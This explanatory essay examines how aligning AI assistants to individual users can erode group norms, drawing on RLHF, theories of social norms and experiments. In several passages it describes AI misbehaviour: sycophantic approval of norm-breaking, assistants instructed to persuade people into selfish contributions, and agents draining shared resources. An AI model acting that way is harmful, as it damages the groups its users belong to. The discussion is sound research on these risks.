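# How AI alignment to individual preferences affects social groups and collective values

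## What does it mean to align an AI system with one person, and with a group?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want it to, or as they judge that it should. An alignment target is whatever developers train the system to match or judge it against. For the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the target has usually been the pooled judgement of many human raters. In the last few years, developers have also used the preferences of the single person using the assistant. Many of the standards people live by, such as a research team's habit of sharing credit or an online forum's insistence on sources, last because many people keep them up together. These standards fit neither target, and an assistant can please every member of a group without having been aligned with the standards they share.

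### Training on human ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then train it on example answers written by people. After that it can respond to requests, but it has no measure of which of two passable answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds one. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like best. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language model from repeating a few stock replies that happen to score well.

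Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. The formula has no term for the rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) contrasts this classical set-up, which assumes that all raters share one hidden reward function, with newer methods.

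Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the example of user A, who prefers a formal answer, and user B, who prefers a casual one. Their choices pull the shared reward in opposite directions, so the two answers score about the same and the model satisfies neither user. If instead 70 of 100 raters choose the formal answer, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.85 in its favour, and a model trained to earn that reward will lean formal with everybody, including the 30 who chose the casual one.

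Aggregate alignment fits one system to people's pooled preferences. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines its target as the average, over all users, of the answers each user's ideal system would give. This average may differ from a standard that the users hold in common.

### Fitting an assistant to one person

Individual alignment, also called personalised alignment, fits an AI system to the preferences of its current user instead of an average across users. Guan and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system stores what it can learn about a user, uses this information when it writes or scores an answer, and updates it from the user's reactions. The information can be stored as plain text added to the prompt, a string of numbers that encodes the user, a small set of model parameters trained for that user alone, or a personal database.

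Some preferences are explicit. For example, a user's attitude to each quality of an answer, such as brevity or technical detail, might be given as a number between −1 (dislikes it) and 1 (likes it). To calculate an answer's reward for that user, the system rates the answer on each quality, multiplies each rating by the user's number for that quality and adds up the results. Other preferences are implicit, and the system has to infer them from chat records, personal details or behaviour. In one of the survey's examples, a user with a business degree keeps asking for practical cases, so the system should explain a blockchain to them as a shared notebook and leave out the cryptography. Most existing methods assume that such preferences stay the same in every context because, according to Guan and colleagues, the alternatives are difficult to build.

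Per-user reward models apply the same arithmetic to RLHF. In Lee and colleagues' version, all users share a small number of reward functions, each of which scores one style, and each user has a personal set of weights over them. The system estimates these weights from a few of the user's past choices, so it doesn't need a separate reward model for each person. The gains on real people are small so far. On PRISM, a dataset of real users' conversations and ratings, the new personalised model correctly predicted 61.8% of choices between two answers, compared with 60.1% for a single shared reward model (guessing would give 50%). Two older personalised methods did no better than the shared model. The improvement was larger on a synthetic benchmark with very diverse users, from 90.4% to 95.3%. Scarce data probably explains part of the difference, since PRISM users have only 5.7 conversations each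 on average.

The personalisation that OpenAI and Google offer to the public relies on much richer material. *Dreaming*, an OpenAI post from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. The first version, in April 2024, saved a list of facts, mostly when a user told ChatGPT to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and selects what to keep, and in June 2026 it began to release a much more capable version. Users can read and correct a summary of what is stored. OpenAI distinguishes instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts that affect what is relevant, such as living near San Francisco. With memory switched on, a request for a Singapore itinerary produces a plan built around the user's wildlife photography and dislike of cramped seating.

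Google took a similar step in January 2026, when it let users choose which of Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to connect to its Gemini assistant (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Gemini could already look things up in these services, but the new feature lets it reason across them (Fortune, 2026). Within two months Google had extended the feature to free users in the United States, though only on personal accounts, not business or education ones (The Keyword, 2026).

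Both products work at the level of the individual account. The store can include what a user's team or community expects, but only as the user describes it or as it appears in their mail.

### Preferences, values and norms

A preference is one person's ranking of options, stated or inferred from choices. Economists write it as an ordering. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), for example, uses A > B to mean that a person prefers A to B. RLHF collects this kind of data.

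A value is a fairly stable standard by which a person or group judges what is worth wanting or doing. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, take this distinction from social science. Values such as equality are abstract and apply across situations, while norms belong to particular settings and roles, like the expectation that a writer discloses sources. They cite in particular the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who analyses a norm in terms of what people expect others to do, what they think others expect of them, and a preference for complying that depends on both.

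That last element makes norms hard to infer from one person. A reviewer might enjoy being scathing but hold back because her colleagues do, and because they would think less of her otherwise. A system that learns from her past reviews will wrongly infer that she likes being polite. If it learns from what she types in private, it will pick up her impatience but may miss why she restrains it.

### The levels at which a target can sit

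Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to draft a harsh review of a colleague's design. What counts as a good draft depends on whether the assistant is meant to be aligned with her or with a group.

| Level | Whose standard counts | What a well-fitted assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| User | The engineer's own wishes | Writes the review as harshly as she asked, in her usual style |
| Group | What her teammates expect of one another | Keeps every criticism of the design, cuts the jibes at its author and suggests a fix for each fault |
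| Organisation | The company's rules and stated values | Asks for evidence behind each charge, since managers may use the review in an appraisal |
| Society | Law and widely shared morality | Declines to write falsehoods or threats, and otherwise leaves the tone to her |

The second row depends on the team. Some teams value bluntness, and an assistant fitted to one of them would write something sharper than a soft-spoken member would choose. Group-level alignment means fitting a system to the values or norms of a particular group, whether or not they favour kindness.

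The last row leaves the most undecided, and Korinek and Balwit suggest this is because large groups tend to agree on less than small ones. A society can rank some pairs of options but has no settled view on many others, so its preferences form a partial ordering. For example, a team of eight may well be able to rank two drafts of a review even though a country has no opinion on them.

This matters because a common design for personalised systems has only two layers. Guan and colleagues propose that universal values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) set the outer limits and that the system serve the user's own preferences within them. The harsh review would satisfy both layers as long as it was truthful and did no serious harm. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts national and industry values below the universal ones and organisational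 values below those, with each level constraining the next, but it leaves out individual values. Neither survey therefore includes both the user and the user's workplace, though many conflicts are likely to arise between the two. Dönmez and Falenska come closer with a universal floor, then local norms of interaction, then personalisation within those bounds, but they only sketch this design.

### Direct and social alignment

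Korinek and Balwit approach the same problem from economics. They ask who the principal is, meaning the person or body a system acts for. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how this affects other people. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are the harms and benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who chose it.

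Their example is a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one version, the polarisation dismays Mark. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he sees the polarisation and carries on. The system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but making the system serve Mark's goals better would help only in the first.

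A socially aligned AI system can still impose externalities, but someone must weigh them and strike the balance that the affected group would choose. The engineer's review may upset her colleague, and the team may accept that because frank reviews catch faults. Korinek and Balwit also apply the idea to groups smaller than society. If members of a club, university or company run an AI system that imposes externalities on the group in breach of its norms, they consider the system socially misaligned at the group level.

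To fit personal assistants, this framework must distinguish the company that builds the assistant from the user who directs it. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be different parties. Individual alignment then means direct alignment with the user as principal, which can differ from what the company wants as well as from what the group wants.

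The other adjustment concerns the norms themselves. The group-level test compares a system's effects with the norms a group has at the time. Suppose assistants make harsh reviews so easy to write that within a year nobody on the team expects restraint. The next harsh review then breaks no norm, so the system passes the test. Testing for that kind of change requires a different standard, such as what the members would say about the new norms on reflection.

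### What alignment research takes as its target

Dönmez and Falenska examined how researchers in language technology choose their alignment targets. They started with roughly 37,000 entries published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and used keyword searches and topic filters to narrow these to 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts and kept 281 papers that deal with the social side of alignment.

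When the 281 papers were sorted by topic, 25 (about 9%) treated alignment as fit to particular users, their intents or their contexts, and 75 treated it as optimising for preference data. The annotators, who could give a paper several labels, marked 31 papers as being about personalisation. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers whose abstracts did not make clear what the system was to be aligned with.

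Dönmez and Falenska conclude that the link to social science in the user-centred papers is "often implicit". These papers model users and the differences between them, but seldom draw on an explicit theory of what people owe one another or how they form their preferences. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a count, because Dönmez and Falenska read only a selection of these papers in full. Their sample also excludes work published outside the ACL Anthology, including most research in human-computer interaction, where social theory may be more common.

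The 25 labels include culture, demographics, politics and humour, but none names a team, a profession or an online community. At least one paper in the collection deals with the stated values of organisations. But groups of this size, in which people know each other's conduct and can reward or punish it, have received little attention as a target for alignment.

Two claims can therefore be tested. The first is that individual alignment can cause norm erosion, meaning that fewer members of a group follow a norm, or expect others to, and that the members would not endorse this change on reflection. This is true only if assistants change how people treat each other in ways those people would regret. The second claim is that someone can define a group-level target well enough to do better than individual alignment. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because a group may disagree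 about its own norms or have norms that treat some of its members badly.

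## In what sense do values belong to groups and not only to individuals?

A research team's habit of sharing credit can be social in several senses. New members learn it from existing ones. Each member may keep to it only because the others do. It may create a trust that no member could have alone. The team may also have committed itself to the habit in a way that still binds members who privately no longer support it. Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others, and each has different consequences for an AI assistant.

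### People learn values from one another

Hardly anyone disputes that culture shapes individual preferences. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with spicy food in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, activates pain receptors, and most non-human mammals avoid plants that contain it. But people in cultures that cook with chillies often prefer spicy food to milder food.

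People also learn what counts as a good reason. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. The bows work very well, but their makers did not know about some of the design trade-offs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

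This claim is about where a value comes from. A woman who learned to love chillies from her family may still love them after she moves abroad, and an assistant can plan her meals without knowing anything about her family. The claim is therefore compatible with individual alignment, but if surroundings shape preferences, an assistant she consults every day may shape hers too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that a system that optimises for people's current preferences may also shift those preferences in undesirable ways.

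### What people prefer depends on what others do and expect

The reviewer who holds back from scathing remarks because her colleagues do has a preference of this kind. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her account of norms on such preferences. It applies to mixed-motive situations, in which people's interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a rule as a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

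1. Each of them knows that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. Each of them prefers to follow the rule in these situations, on condition that she has two beliefs:
   - *Empirical expectation:* she believes that enough people in the population follow the rule.
   - *Normative expectation:* she believes that enough people expect her to follow it, in the sense that they think she ought to. In a stronger version, she also believes that they want her to follow it and may punish her if she does not.

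On this definition a norm can exist while nobody follows it, because people may have the conditional preference but lack the expectations that would trigger it. The population follows the norm when enough people have those expectations and act on them. *Habits of the Mind* (Bicchieri 2012) adds that a norm survives only if enough people have both the expectations and the conditional preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will.

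Suppose two colleagues review each other's designs. If both are restrained, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are scathing, each gets 2. If only one is scathing, she gets 4, because she saves time and looks clever, and the other gets 1. Going by these payoffs alone, each does better by being scathing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

Bicchieri models a norm as a deduction from a person's payoff:

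utility = own payoff − k × (largest loss that a breach causes to anyone except the person who commits it)

Here k measures how much a person cares about the norm. A scathing review of a restrained colleague lowers the colleague's payoff from 3 to 1, so the reviewer's utility falls from 4 to 4 − 2k. If k is more than one half, this is less than the 3 she would get from restraint. But if her colleague is already scathing, the norm no longer applies to him, and she does better by being scathing too. Each reviewer therefore wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual harshness are both stable, and the reviewers' expectations determine which one they settle on, so a norm can collapse even though nobody's values have changed.

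### Some goods exist only if people share them

In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues against the view that the value of any state of affairs is the sum of its value to individuals. That view fits many of what economists call public goods. A flood barrier protects a whole town, and the townspeople can only afford it together, but it provides each household with a dry house, which a rich enough household could in principle secure for itself.

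No speaker could have a language's powers of expression to herself, because a word has meaning only against a background of other words and of people who use them. The same is true of a culture that makes certain ways of living possible. Taylor concludes that anyone who values what people can say or do within a culture must also value the culture, because it is part of those activities and not only a means to them.

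He also describes goods that depend on a shared understanding of their worth. Friendship is one, because two people are friends only if both see the relationship that way. A climate of trust in a team seems similar. One member can be trusting on her own, but she can safely admit a mistake in a meeting only if the others understand such admissions as she does, and everyone knows they do.

### A group can hold a commitment that no member holds alone

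The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts with the example of two people, Jack and Sue, out for a walk together. If Jack strides off ahead without a word, Sue has the right to rebuke him, which she wouldn't have if they merely happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains this right by saying that Jack and Sue have a joint commitment to walk as a body. They made this commitment together rather than each making a separate one, and neither can cancel it without the other's agreement.

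She extends this account to beliefs and values. A poetry group might settle on the view that a poem's last line is moving, even though each member privately finds it flat. The view then belongs to the group, and members can rebuke anyone who bluntly contradicts it in discussion. Similarly, a laboratory that has agreed to name every contributor to its papers may still be committed to doing so after each scientist comes to think the practice excessive.

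Bicchieri's conditional preference gives a person no reason to conform once she stops expecting others to, whereas Gilbert's joint commitment stays in force until the parties release one another.

### How alignment researchers use these ideas

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that developers need to align AI systems and the institutions around them together. They describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics on a platform, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. They blame part of what gets lost along the way on models that represent what people value as a ranking of options.

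One of their objections is that such models reduce social meanings to private utilities. When an audience applauds at the end of a concert, a preference ranking can record that each listener prefers clapping to sitting still, but not that clapping in a concert hall is how people express appreciation. Philosophers call a rule constitutive if it makes an act count as something in this way. A speed limit, by contrast, only regulates driving, which would exist without it. A modeller who uses only preferences must either give each listener a private reward for clapping or explain the custom by some benefit it brings, and both explanations miss what the listeners think they are doing.

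Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record a value together with its justification and social context. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They treat preferences as evidence about people's values and norms, and hold that an AI system should be aligned with the standards that suit its social role. In their view, RLHF already works this way, even if its users describe it differently. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm, and seldom whether they would want it for themselves. The raters are therefore judging whether the answer is good of its kind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds the difficulty that the standard is fixed when the raters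 give their judgements, while users and the world keep changing.

A general-purpose assistant fills its role well when it learns its user's preferences, admits when it is unsure of them, leaves hard choices to her, and respects other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, so a group can influence an assistant that serves only one of its members. Where no agreement exists, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, although this gives a lot of discretion to whoever works out what those norms are.

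Leibo and colleagues doubt that alignment is the right aim. In a 2024 paper, they describe a society as a group of people who may disagree deeply about values but have norms and institutions for settling conflicts. In their theory of appropriateness, people mostly decide how to act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and answer by completing a pattern learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. Disapproval can teach a norm even when its target never hears it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers.

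Strictly, this definition covers only conventions that hold among strangers. The customs of a family or a circle of friends have what Leibo and colleagues call narrow scope, and the review etiquette of a small team probably does too. But their practical proposal covers groups of any size. They want many different assistants that communities can adjust to their own standards, because a comedy writer and a kindergarten teacher need different things and a single standard would please neither. They do not assume that appropriate behaviour is good behaviour, and one of their examples is the finding that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, and are asked to do them, more often than men.

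### A take-home exam

Edelman and colleagues mention a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. They use the case to show that the instruction "be helpful" gives very little guidance, since the assistant could give the answers, refuse, or explain the underlying concepts, and could defend any of these as helpful.

We can test all these proposals by adding some detail to the case. Suppose the class and its lecturer have agreed that students may use their books but no outside help. The student is short of time and asks the assistant to answer question three. The table applies each proposal to her request.

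| Approach | What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Matching her preferences | Her request and her past choices | Writes the answer in her style |
| Thick models of value (Edelman and colleagues) | What the exam is for, and what she would stand by on reflection | Explains that an answer she did not write cannot show what she knows, and offers to help her plan her remaining time |
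| Role standards (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | What students and teachers have agreed a study assistant should do | Declines, and offers only the help that the agreement allows |
| Appropriateness (Leibo and colleagues) | How people on this course treat such help | Declines if they disapprove of it, and answers if they regard it as normal |

The last three approaches lead to much the same behaviour as long as everybody keeps to the agreement, but they can differ if practice has drifted. Suppose that most of the class now uses assistants in exams and nobody objects, though the rule has not changed. An assistant that follows local practice would write the answer, because disapproval is no longer the convention. One that follows role standards would probably keep to the agreement until the parties changed it. One with a thick model of value would consider whether the students could justify the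 new practice to one another, and those who still work alone would have good reason to reject it.

The appropriateness approach therefore has the same weakness as Korinek and Balwit's group-level test, because it uses current practice as the standard even if assistants helped to change that practice.

### Can individual preferences represent all of this?

An economist might accept all these examples and still think individual preferences are enough. People care about each other's welfare and about doing what others do and expect, so a good enough model of each person would already account for the group. Edelman and colleagues grant that preference models can "technically" represent social behaviour in this way.

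This reply works well for predicting behaviour. Bicchieri's definition mentions only individuals, their beliefs and their conditional preferences, and Dönmez and Falenska class her framework among those that connect the individual level with the cultural one. In the example of the two reviewers, it predicts that people with identical values will be restrained in one team and harsh in another. Leibo and colleagues concede that theories in which people maximise their preferences can explain many of the same facts as their own. They argue that theirs is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, whereas its rivals need both a drive to maximise and a list of preferences. This argument isn't strong, because a network that has absorbed an entire culture is a large assumption, even if it counts as one mechanism. They also offer no experiment in which the two kinds of theory make different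 predictions.

A preference model still needs the right data, because one reviewer's restraint in one team can look like a taste for politeness. The assistant could ask her what she would do if her colleagues changed, or learn from teams with different habits.

Reasons are more contested. A ranking shows what someone chooses but not why. Edelman and colleagues note that a person who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have responded by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by modelling people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which conditions to exclude, and that the rankings cannot settle this. They seem to be right about rankings, though the individual could still supply the missing judgement without her group.

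Concern for others also does not capture the reasoning of people who ask "what should *we* do?" Suppose two people must each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. High is obviously the right choice. But a person who asks only what is best for her, given what the other does, can conclude only that she should match the other. Altruism doesn't solve the problem, because if each adds the other's payoff to her own, the payoffs just double to 4 and 2. People who ask what they should do together choose High at once. An individualist can predict their choice by adding a rule that people aim for the outcome that is best for everyone, but then the rule, rather than their preferences, explains the choice.

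A different difficulty is that the strength of people's preferences cannot explain who has standing to complain. A passer-by might want Jack and Sue to stay together as much as Sue does, but he has no right to rebuke Jack for striding off, and Sue does. Individualists can explain this difference, but they need more than preferences to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared activities out of the interlocking intentions of individuals. Where participants have obligations to each other, he traces these mainly to ordinary moral duties, such as the duty not to let people down after encouraging them to rely on you. On this view, Sue's complaint is genuine and doesn't require a commitment that belongs to the pair.

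If the student changes her mind about the exam agreement, an assistant that models her preferences will update its model to match. But according to both Gilbert and Bratman, her classmates may still have a complaint against her, and the assistant can take that into account only if it knows what she owes them.

The two sides may disagree less about shared goods than they appear to. An individualist can agree that nobody could have a living language alone and still hold that its value lies entirely in what it does for each speaker. Taylor would answer that we cannot describe what a language does for its speakers without referring to the language itself. Observing how the speakers behave is unlikely to settle this disagreement.

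A more practical problem for AI assistants, whichever side is right, is that developers generally collect only narrow preferences, such as which of two answers a rater prefers or what one user asks for. A person could in principle also rank whole states of society, including one in which her language has died out. Suppose the speakers of a minority language find it slightly easier to let their assistants translate everything at work into the majority language. Each of them saves a little effort, and her choice alone won't noticeably change the state of the language. They all get the translations they prefer, but developers never collect their preferences about whether the language survives.

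## How could assistants that serve each user well weaken a norm that the users share?

A norm can disappear in the same way as the minority language, without any assistant making a mistake, because each assistant weighs benefits and drawbacks for its own user while the norm depends on what many people do.

Developers tend to build assistants with one user in mind. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when such assistants involve other people. They note that the usual chat format has a single role for human input, and that memory, preferences and authority are often tied to one person. The harms they discuss include exposing one person's stored data to another. In theory, norms could weaken in at least four ways without any such breach.

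### Advice that saves the user a cost which others bear

Suppose ten colleagues keep shared notes on how their systems work. Each can spend an afternoon improving the notes. She loses 3 units of value by doing so, and every member of the team, herself included, gains 1. Each asks her own assistant whether to do it.

| Number of other colleagues who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she skips |
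|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

If she skips, she saves 3 and gives up only the 1 she would have gained from her own work, so she is better off by 2 whatever the others do. A faithful assistant that counts only these payoffs will advise her to skip. The other nine assistants give the same advice, and everyone ends up with 0 instead of 7. Economists call this a public-goods problem. More accurate estimates of each user's payoffs wouldn't solve it, because all the advice was already correct.

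AI agents that act for people can also use up a resource they all need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of agents that draw on a shared daily pool of credits for an online service. Together they use up the pool early, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent used little. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each had the goal of maintaining their own electricity supply, with no instruction to protect a shared reserve. They drained the reserve, which reduced their own later supply.

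People can ignore an assistant's advice. If assistants do weaken a shared norm in this way, we would expect them to recommend the option that saves the user money or effort but burdens others, and users to follow that recommendation. We would also expect contributions to fall more among people with assistants than among similar people without them.

The best evidence concerns the second step. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,283 people played a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and chose how many to give towards preventing a flood. If the group gave less than an average of 6 per player, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept. In some groups, each player talked to an AI assistant that the researchers had told to encourage smaller contributions.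 Groups without an assistant met the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds, compared with 2.54 for groups with the assistant and 2.04 when it also tailored its arguments to the player. Average bonuses were $0.68, $0.54 and $0.49 respectively. The assistants lowered average contributions by less than one token, but the groups had so little to spare that many missed the target.

These assistants were following instructions to persuade, so the experiment shows that selfish advice can work, but not that an ordinary assistant would give it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) suggests that advice has limits. Its participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. A single gift to charity is different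 from a norm that colleagues keep up together, but people evidently don't always follow advice when real money is at stake.

### How one departure can spread

Unlike in the example of the notes, people who share a norm care what the others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled people's conditions for joining in as thresholds. He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she did.

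The same idea applies to complying with a norm. Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, where each person's threshold is the number of others who must comply before that person will. At first all ten comply. Then the person with threshold 0, who would have complied even alone, takes her assistant's advice and stops. The person with threshold 9 now sees only eight others complying, so he stops. That leaves the person with threshold 8 with only seven others, so he stops too, and so on until the person with threshold 1 is alone and also stops.

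If the person with threshold 9 is the first to stop, the other nine carry on, because the person with threshold 8 still sees eight others complying. In this group, when a person with threshold *m* stops, exactly *m* people go on complying.

Other groups are much sturdier. If nobody's threshold is higher than 5, any one person can stop without causing anyone else to, because each of the remaining nine still sees eight others following the norm. Even four people could stop at once without setting off the rest. The damage an assistant does therefore depends on whom it persuades and on how many people can stop before others follow, and an assistant that knows only its own user can't observe either.

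Granovetter used a hypothetical crowd of 100 to show that a group's behavior can be a misleading guide to its members' attitudes. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. One person starts to riot, the next joins, and eventually all 100 take part. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, even though the two crowds have almost identical attitudes. By the same reasoning, the collapse of a norm in a team is poor evidence that its members had stopped caring about it.

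Real groups are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. But assistants could also make things worse by leading many people to abandon a norm at once, since many users rely on a few similar models. A norm that could survive four people abandoning it may not survive ten doing so together. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that AI agents given the same warning crowded together, which left the group worse off.

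### Approval in place of disapproval

Groups enforce many norms through disapproval alone. *Monetary and non Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2002) tested this with a public-goods game. Average contributions and earnings rose when players could express disapproval of one another without imposing fines, although fines raised contributions further.

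In the example of the notes, suppose that each colleague's disapproval lowers the payoff of a person who skips by 0.25. If all nine disapprove, she loses 2.25, which is more than the 2 she gains by skipping, so she contributes. If only seven disapprove, she loses 1.75, so she skips.

An assistant could upset this balance from either side. It might tell the person who skipped that she was right to protect her time, so that her colleagues' disapproval hurts less. This would be sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or approve of its user more than the facts warrant. Or it might listen patiently to a colleague's complaint about her, so that he never raises it with her or anyone else. The second possibility is easy to overlook because it requires no flattery. The group may learn nothing from a complaint made only to an assistant, though it could have learned from the same complaint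 shared as gossip among colleagues.

If an assistant's approval weakens norms in this way, people who break a norm and then talk to a supportive assistant should feel less need to make amends than people who talk to a neutral one. Experimenters have begun to test this. Colleagues should also complain to each other less, and breaches should then become more common. If breaches increased but people gave and received disapproval as before, that would suggest a different cause.

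### Cheap output and shared reviewing

Assistants can also weaken a norm by making work faster to produce but no faster to check. For example, the ten colleagues might each write one report a week and spend an hour reading someone else's. If assistants let them write three reports in the time that one used to take, the team needs thirty hours of reading but still has only ten. Either twenty reports go unread, or all thirty get twenty minutes each. An author deciding whether to write a third report weighs its value to her against her own time, but not against the hour a reader would need.

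People may then stop following the norm because they expect others not to follow it. A colleague who reads carefully but finds that others have only skimmed his reports has less reason to continue, especially if he suspects that they did not check their own reports either. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) analyses how individual choices to hand work to an AI system, and to verify the result, add up across a population. It identifies a free-rider problem, in which cooperation benefits society in the long run but brings each person very little benefit in the short run. People may also hide their use of AI from a group that disapproves of it, which would make it harder for readers to know which reports need the most care.

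This route depends on assistants speeding up writing more than reading. If they also cut the time for a careful reading to twenty minutes, the team can handle thirty reports in its usual ten hours. Evidence for this route would be submissions per author rising faster than the group's capacity to review, followed by longer queues or shallower reviews. Reviewers who don't use assistants would probably cut back too, because the extra load also falls on them.

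### Help that removes the need for contact

A new employee who doesn't know how to file a report used to have to ask someone. She might also learn from that person that people at the company thank whoever helped them, or that nobody sends reports on a Friday. An assistant can answer her question faster, but without teaching her these norms.

Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, describes a conflict between two functions of work. Cooperation at work is productive, but it also teaches people to get along with strangers whose views and interests differ from theirs, and it gives them a network of acquaintances. AI may help production by reducing the need for cooperation, but people may then get less practice at it.

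If this happens, newcomers with assistants should do their tasks as well as earlier newcomers did, but ask colleagues fewer questions and be worse at predicting what those colleagues would disapprove of. The effect should start with newcomers and spread as long-standing members leave. But an assistant that knows the unwritten rules could teach newcomers those rules, so researchers would also need to check what newcomers learn from it.

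The closest experiment is *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), in which 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars towards each other by remote control on a road with room for only one. Drivers earned more for arriving sooner, and giving way slowed them down. When they did all the steering themselves and could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you", they took turns giving way in 24.7% of rounds. When the cars swerved automatically at the last moment, turn-taking fell to zero, and drivers sent messages on 15.3% of occasions, down from 42.3%.

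Automatic braking did no such harm. When drivers with automatic braking could also message each other, pairs took turns in 32.0% of rounds. Braking gave the drivers time to work out who should give way, whereas automatic steering decided this for them.

This happened partly because automatic steering changed the payoffs. Once drivers can't crash head-on, going straight is at least as good for them as giving way. But in cars with both braking and steering aids, taking turns would still have had the highest payoff, and pairs did so in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have stopped seeing the road as a shared problem. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, again found that assistance improved performance but favoured self-centred driving.

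The 2023 experiment also included 15 pairs who had automatic steering for five rounds and then drove without it for five more. They gave way no more often in the later rounds. This is limited evidence of lasting damage, because these pairs had never had the chance to form a habit of taking turns, and five rounds gave them little time to start one.

### Why better alignment with users might not help

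Jonker concludes from cases like these that a technology can do exactly what its users want and still damage the settings in which they cooperate. He calls the study of such effects on relations between people "social alignment", a term that Korinek and Balwit apply instead to a system's goals.

Jonker's main concept is the cooperative interface, meaning the norms, practices and technologies through which people cooperate. An office door is part of this interface. Because the occupant could have shut it, an open door signals that colleagues may come in. An open-plan office removes this signal, and Jonker cites research in which such offices reduced face-to-face contact. Similarly, a personal assistant may change what it means to ask a colleague for help, whatever answers the assistant gives.

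Jonker argues that making cooperation one more goal for a well-aligned system may not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how people and institutions respond, which lies outside the system. He adds that people often form and revise their goals by cooperating, so they cannot always specify them beforehand. To model how people and institutions respond, developers would need data on whole groups, and the records of individual users are a poor substitute.

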